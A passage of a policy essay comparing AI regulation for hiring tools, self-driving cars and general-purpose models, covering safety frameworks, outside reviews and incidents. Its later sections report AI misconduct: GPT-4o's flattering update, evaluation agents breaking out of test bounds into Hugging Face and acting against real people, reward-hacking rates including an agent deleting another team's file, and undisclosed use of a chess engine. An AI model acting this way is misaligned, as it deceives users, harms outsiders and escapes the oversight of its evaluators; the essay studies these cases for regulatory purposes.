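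The measure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a hypothetical retailer's program screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and passes 400 of the men and 280 of the women:

- selection rate for men: 400 / 1,000 = 40 per cent
- selection rate for women: 280 / 800 = 35 per cent
- impact ratio for women: 35 / 40 = 0.875

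For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as the employer publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

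Any two auditors with the same data would calculate the same ratio, so the law had solved a problem that the European standards committee is still struggling with. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report.

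The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers that use the same program, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs.

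Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt tool or is breaking the law. Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

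The published ratios were suspiciously high. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be rational for the employer, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the law's fines. Those fines reach $1,500 a day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation.

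### Whether the law or the metric failed

Two years later, enforcement was still weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog, reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

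Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, did little enforcement on its own initiative, and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The agency agreed to most of the state's recommendations. A system that relies on complaints was always likely to struggle, since rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them, let alone whether the law covers it.

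Several faults in the city's law would remain even if a perfect measure of discrimination replaced the impact ratio. Employers could still decide that their tools were exempt and keep bad results to themselves, and the agency would still be waiting for complaints. The law also places its duties on employers, although the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. *Null Compliance* adds that the city keeps no central collection of audits, so inspectors have to search for them one website at a time.

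Another fault of the law is that employers that share a vendor may pool their records for an audit, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the vendor's other customers together pass 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96. That figure is correct for the vendor's customers as a whole, but an applicant to the first employer can learn almost nothing from it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let an employer leave out some historical data if it discloses the choice, and that they largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool and interpret the evidence.

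The metric depends heavily on luck when groups are small. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men, and each of 40 women from a small ethnic group also has a 40 per cent chance of passing, the women's ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in eight. The city's rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that this exclusion removed a fifth of all ratios, most of them for indigenous groups that were already marginalised.

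The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. A program that chose the best-qualified men and a random selection of women could score a perfect 1.0. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell auditing software, warn other cities against copying the law unchanged because of problems they found with the data requirements, the groups covered and the ratio itself.

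Correcting the metric would improve the published audits, but it would not produce most of the missing ones. Nobody knows how many employers use such tools or what the ratios were before the law took effect, so no one can show whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

### How vehicle rules combine a safety case with monitoring

A self-driving car faces too many situations to cover with a fixed list of tests, so vehicle regulators have moved towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that link claims to evidence. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is the best-known example of this approach. It requires a company to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, answer a long list of prompts about hazards it might have overlooked, and have an independent assessor examine the argument, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

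The standard also requires the company to keep checking the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. For example, a company might claim that its vehicle leaves cyclists at least a metre and a half of space when it overtakes them. The indicator would be the number of closer passes per thousand miles. If that number rises above its limit, the claim is false and the company has to respond, even if no cyclist has been hurt. But UL 4600 is voluntary, and a company can choose indicators it expects to meet.

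The United Nations is turning the same ideas into law. Its forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, writes regulations that many countries apply through type approval, in which one country's authority approves a model and the others accept its decision. The draft regulation on automated driving systems covers the whole driving task and requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approving authority looks at several kinds of evidence.

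The safety case for a hypothetical driverless taxi would claim, for example, that the taxi detects standing water and stops, and would cite tests to support this. An auditor would examine the company's safety management system, including whether reports of flooded streets reach the engineers. The authority could test the taxi on a track and on public roads. After approval, the company would have to monitor its fleet and report safety-critical events. If taxis kept driving into deep water, the claim in the safety case would prove false, and the authority could demand a correction or withdraw its approval.

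Management systems have a mixed record in other industries, partly because auditors often see only the paperwork. Here the audit is one of several checks, and monitoring can show that the auditor was wrong.

The forum's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for a vote scheduled for June. If it is adopted, countries have six months to object under the treaty that governs these regulations, so it could not take effect before about the start of 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how vehicles approved under it perform. The United States is not a party to this treaty. A parallel text under another treaty is open to the United States and China, but it leaves each country to write its own law.

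Setting a numerical standard is much easier for a narrow task, as in the older UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Its guidance describes a model human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. No comparable formula exists for city streets, where a careful driver also has to judge whether a child on the pavement is about to run after a ball.

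### Fifty-seven million miles without a driver

The best crash evidence comes from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), all of whom worked for Waymo, compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. The study covers the miles driven with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

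Waymo's vehicles were in 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than the human rate would predict. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because these crashes were rare in both groups. The reduction was 96 per cent, with an interval from 87 to 99, for crashes between vehicles at intersections with any reported injury. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types examined.

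This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for hiring tools. Waymo had to report its crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the count, and an injury is a fairly definite event. Waymo supplied the mileage and its staff chose the methods, but other researchers can repeat much of the calculation with different assumptions.

The figures for human drivers are less certain, because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police and the researchers had to estimate how many injuries were missing. The figures also include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Doing better than this average benefits the public, but it does not show that a vehicle matches the competent and careful driver in the UN draft.

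Deaths are too rare to compare at this mileage. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles. By the rule of three from software testing, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower than the national one. Waymo would change its software many times over that distance, so the total would combine results from a series of products.

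An average over all crashes can also miss a specific fault. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, some of them after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software in December. Cameras on the buses revealed the problem, which crash statistics would have missed because no child had been hurt.

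The crash record also cannot show that safety cases or UN-style audits work, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal rule required Waymo to submit a safety case before it drove those miles. The results are evidence only about Waymo's vehicles on the roads it chose. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service.

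### Why the clearest metric had the weakest results

The three fields differ in what a regulator can see and do:

| | Medical devices | Hiring tools in New York | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Yes; FDA authorises a stated use | Weak; the employer decides whether the law applies | Yes; specified roads, speeds and conditions |
| Countable harm | Partly; many missed diagnoses never come to light | Selection rates are countable, unfair rejections rarely are | Mostly; crashes and injuries |
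| Power to inspect | FDA reviews the evidence before sale and can inspect the maker | Mostly after complaints; little reach over vendors | Under the UN draft, audits and tests before approval; in the United States, mainly investigations afterwards |
| Power to withdraw | Seizure, court orders and recalls | Fines for a missing audit or notice, but no penalty for a poor ratio | Recalls and suspended permits; withdrawal of approval under the UN draft |

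Of the three, hiring has the simplest metric and the least information about results. Vehicle regulators have no agreed test of safe driving in a city, but California was still able to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks of one dragging a pedestrian. It didn't need a general measure of driving ability to do this, because dragging a pedestrian is unacceptable by any reasonable measure.

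The three fields also differ in many other ways, including the age and budget of the agencies, and a crash attracts more attention than a rejected job application. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. An agency with a strong power also may not use it well. Lee and colleagues found that 20 recalls of AI devices had stayed open for more than three years.

A defined use looks particularly important, though, because the other powers depend on it. The FDA can tell that a monitor advertised as predicting a crisis is being sold for a use it didn't authorise, and a vehicle authority can tell that an automated taxi has left its approved area. But New York's inspectors often cannot tell whether their law covers a hiring program.

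The city could fix much of this without a better metric. It could require employers to register every program that scores or ranks applicants, including those they consider exempt, and to send the city every completed audit. It could also forbid employers to use a program if its vendor refuses to give the auditor access. Inspectors could then distinguish an employer that has no such program from one that is withholding an unfavourable audit.

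## General-purpose models: company frameworks, outside review and incidents

A vehicle authority can tell when a driverless taxi has left its approved area because the approval states where it may drive. Nobody can define such a limit for a general-purpose model. People use the same model to fix code, summarise contracts and ask about a rash, and its provider keeps changing it. In the year after launching GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. To write a change plan of the kind American medical regulators accept, a provider would have to predict how each update would affect uses it never listed.

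These models also have no European standards. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any. The Commission points providers to its Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard, although the Code gives no presumption of conformity. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has nevertheless applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

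### What companies have to do

The Code's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Each provider writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess and control such risks.

Three American states rely on similar documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*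 (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

OpenAI uses one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address both California's law and the European Code. The framework lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its influences, although the Commission judged that standard a poor fit for the AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models the company uses internally. OpenAI (2026) describes an older document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach.

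The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. An outsider with access to the records could check whether the group met and what it advised, but would find it much harder to check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

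The legal duties and the Code's commitments divide in much the same way:

| Duty | Where it applies | Can an outsider check it without an agreed test of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | EU Code, California, New York | Yes |
| Assign responsibility for risk | EU Code | Yes |
| Report incidents on time | California, New York | Yes, once the outsider knows of the incident |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, but the quality of the audit is harder to judge |
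| Give risk staff enough resources | EU Code | Partly; budgets are easy to count, but "enough" is a judgement |
| Promote a healthy risk culture | EU Code | Barely |
| Keep systemic risk acceptable | EU Code | No |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) details a provider's duty to assign responsibility across four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An inspector can ask who holds each role and would notice if the person who owns a risk also vouches for its control.

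The duties near the bottom of the table matter most for safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The Commission has requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how many safety incidents they had this year, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response.

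### A company's threshold under outside review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an unusually definite threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

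Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public report was literally defensible but understated the acceleration. A reporting standard could prevent this by requiring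 a company to report its estimate and the range around it, not just which side of the threshold it thinks it is on.

METR also made its own estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind it:

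| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

There is good evidence of an acceleration, but we cannot tell from the figures whether it has passed a threshold of exactly two times the baseline. The result also depends on which baseline is used. An annual rise of 20 index points is twice a baseline of 10 but only 1.67 times a baseline of 12. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and two careful analysts could date that period differently.

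On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Because the policy used the word "expect", the company could act without waiting for a conclusive measurement. A more optimistic company could use the same wording to conclude that it had not met the threshold, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

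### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR had much better access than most outside evaluators. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included training data on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

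Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under different terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but that is weak evidence of openness because the reviewers had much less confidential material to reveal.

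Redaction matters more when the hidden evidence is ambiguous, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A second reviewer would be most useful in such a case, but one working from the public text cannot repeat the analysis. A standard could keep trade secrets out of the public report and still require the company to give a regulator the full version.

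Outside review can work even without an accepted evaluation method. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the same subject, it agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence did not establish this. It judged a staff survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that anyone with the survey could confirm. Anthropic prepared a revised version in response.

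These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they did so as participants in a pilot exercise.

### Who is independent enough to review

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is developing a way to score outside evaluators. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a July workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. Evaluators should understand the subject, know how to run evaluations and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

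METR is a useful test of the last criterion. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free tokens for using the company's models. According to METR, several large developers have given it access and tokens, and it also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. The access is probably more of a problem than the tokens, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to do the next review has some reason not to antagonise it, even if nobody applies pressure. A scoring system can reveal this dependence, but removing it would require a legal right of access.

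The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. Its task is still easier than agreeing on a test for dangerous behaviour, because officials can look up contracts, payments and professional experience. Illinois will need similar criteria by 2028. Unless the state also tells auditors what to measure, they may do little more than check whether a company followed its own framework.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

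In November 2026 OpenAI adopted safety cases for its models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. This is better than a single decision before release, because a company has less to lose by stopping a model that nobody uses yet.

How much an outsider can check depends on the claim. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could order halts on a sample of jobs and time them without understanding how the model works. To check a claim that the model would not try to evade its controls, the inspector would first have to decide which evaluations count as evidence. A safety case needs both kinds of claim, and a company could make its case look strong by putting most of the detail into the claims that are easy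 to prove.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's most instructive failure came before these reforms. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. The new version flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

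OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Testing each change separately could not reveal this combined effect.

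The company had several signals before the release:

| Signal | What it indicated | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results | Counted it in favour of release |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Gave it the most weight |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered harm by malicious users | Did not use them to look for flattery |
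| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Overruled them |
| Test for flattery | No such test in the release process | Had no result to consider |

The gap in the last row is the easiest to fix. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk, but nobody had turned the principle into a test that could stop a release. A standard could require a provider to list every behaviour it publicly rules out and name the test that would detect it, or admit it has none. Aviation developers keep a similar record linking each requirement to code. An inspector could find missing tests by reading the list, even without knowing how to measure flattery.

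Such a list might not have changed the decision. OpenAI gave its good numbers more weight than its testers' vague unease. Testers also raise false alarms, so a rule letting any tester block a release would be hard to defend. A more reasonable rule would require testers to put their objections in writing and whoever overrules them to give a reason. After the incident, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

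Monitoring after release worked much faster than the tests. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A provider of a general-purpose model should be able to do this, and an authority could test whether it can. But flattery is easy to notice in conversation. If an update had made the model slightly worse at warning about drug interactions, users might not have noticed for months.

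### Agents that left the bounds of an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation went outside the bounds of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Product standards normally protect people from products on the market, but this harm came from testing a model before release. A standard for evaluations would therefore have to cover how evaluators conduct a test as well as what they measure. It should also apply to governments. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test.

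Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and apparently caused no real harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. It had not told them to stay off the open internet, and it could not monitor the evaluation in real time.

A short pilot might well have missed the danger. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, 20 runs would all have stayed within bounds nearly one time in five. AISI drew three lessons for evaluators, about internet access, live monitoring and test design. Together with the missing instruction, they could become requirements that an inspector can check:

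- The evaluator gives agents internet access only after recording why the test needs it.
- The instructions state which systems and people are off limits.
- Someone watches the evaluation live and can block actions outside its scope.
- The design assumes that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limits what it can do if it does.

The access and monitoring rules would probably have helped most in July. Instructions are weaker protection. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of security tasks and audited 1,518 runs. The strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. OpenAI tightened controls on network access and permissions in response to its own incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also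 paused its largest planned run of one type of training.

An evaluator who follows these rules and shuts off the internet learns less about what a model could do with it, and the model may behave differently if it recognises an artificial setting. The evaluator can reduce these problems by building a more realistic imitation of the internet, whereas an outside company has no way to consent to being part of somebody else's test.

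### Ranking models without a pass mark

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs the same 17 safety tests on models from many developers. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a good result by cheating. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was using.

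Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows very large differences:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this list is too large to be due to chance, though the gap between the two OpenAI models might be. The ranking is already useful to a company choosing an agent, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable cheating, and a single limit for every use would be difficult to choose. At the measured rates, an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about 8 times a day if it ran on Astra and 628 times if it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating 8 times a day might be tolerable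 if the agent were taking shortcuts in formatting spreadsheets, but not if it were falsifying safety inspections.

Regulators could still use the ranking without agreeing on a limit. The European draft on high-risk systems requires providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If several models cheat in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, a provider whose model cheats in half can hardly argue that a lower rate is not technically possible. It would have to challenge the test or explain why its model is acceptable anyway.

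The provider might have grounds to dispute the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Published rates of cheating also vary widely. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passes on his tasks, and cites earlier audits that found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs and in 0.3 per cent of logs. The researchers used different models and, as in the studies of automation bias, calculated their rates from different totals.

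Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked an Astra model to play chess in a test of its "ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five attempts, and lost. Five games is a small sample, and the model can still fairly be criticised for not disclosing the program. But the first instruction left room for an honest misunderstanding, so a standard would need to define which shortcuts are forbidden before testers counted them.

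### Whether to write standards now

Some of this evidence supports waiting. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The European committees have spent more than three years on standards for high-risk systems and have not finished. A benchmark they chose today for general-purpose models could be too easy for the leading ones by the time it was published.

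A weak harmonised standard could be worse than none because of its legal effect. If a cited standard had copied OpenAI's release tests in early 2025, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have met it, and OpenAI could have claimed a presumption of conformity for a model it had to withdraw within days.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because in the meantime companies write the thresholds, decide whether to admit reviewers and negotiate what the public may read. They can also change the rules. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety framework was out of date and began to rewrite it. That was probably the right decision, and it supports the warning about rules that age quickly. But a company could also rewrite its framework because it finds one of its own limits inconvenient.

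OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules and California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. It also wants to develop standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. Those developers know the technology best, but they would be choosing rules for their competitors. On the December tracker, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic would meet a 5 per cent limit on cheating, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon would exceed it. That limit might be sensible, but the companies whose models meet it should not be the only ones to choose it.

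The objection to early standards applies most strongly to named benchmarks and pass marks. It applies much less to rules on live monitoring, written objections, reporting an estimate with its range, or disclosing redactions, because these don't depend on which test the evaluator uses. These rules could still become outdated. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. If the reports are right, a rule that relies on one monitoring method may not work for later agents.

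A committee could limit this risk by publishing the rules on conduct first and putting any benchmarks in a separate document that expires after a year unless the committee renews it. A provider would then automatically lose the benefit of an outdated test, without an authority first having to prove that the test no longer worked.
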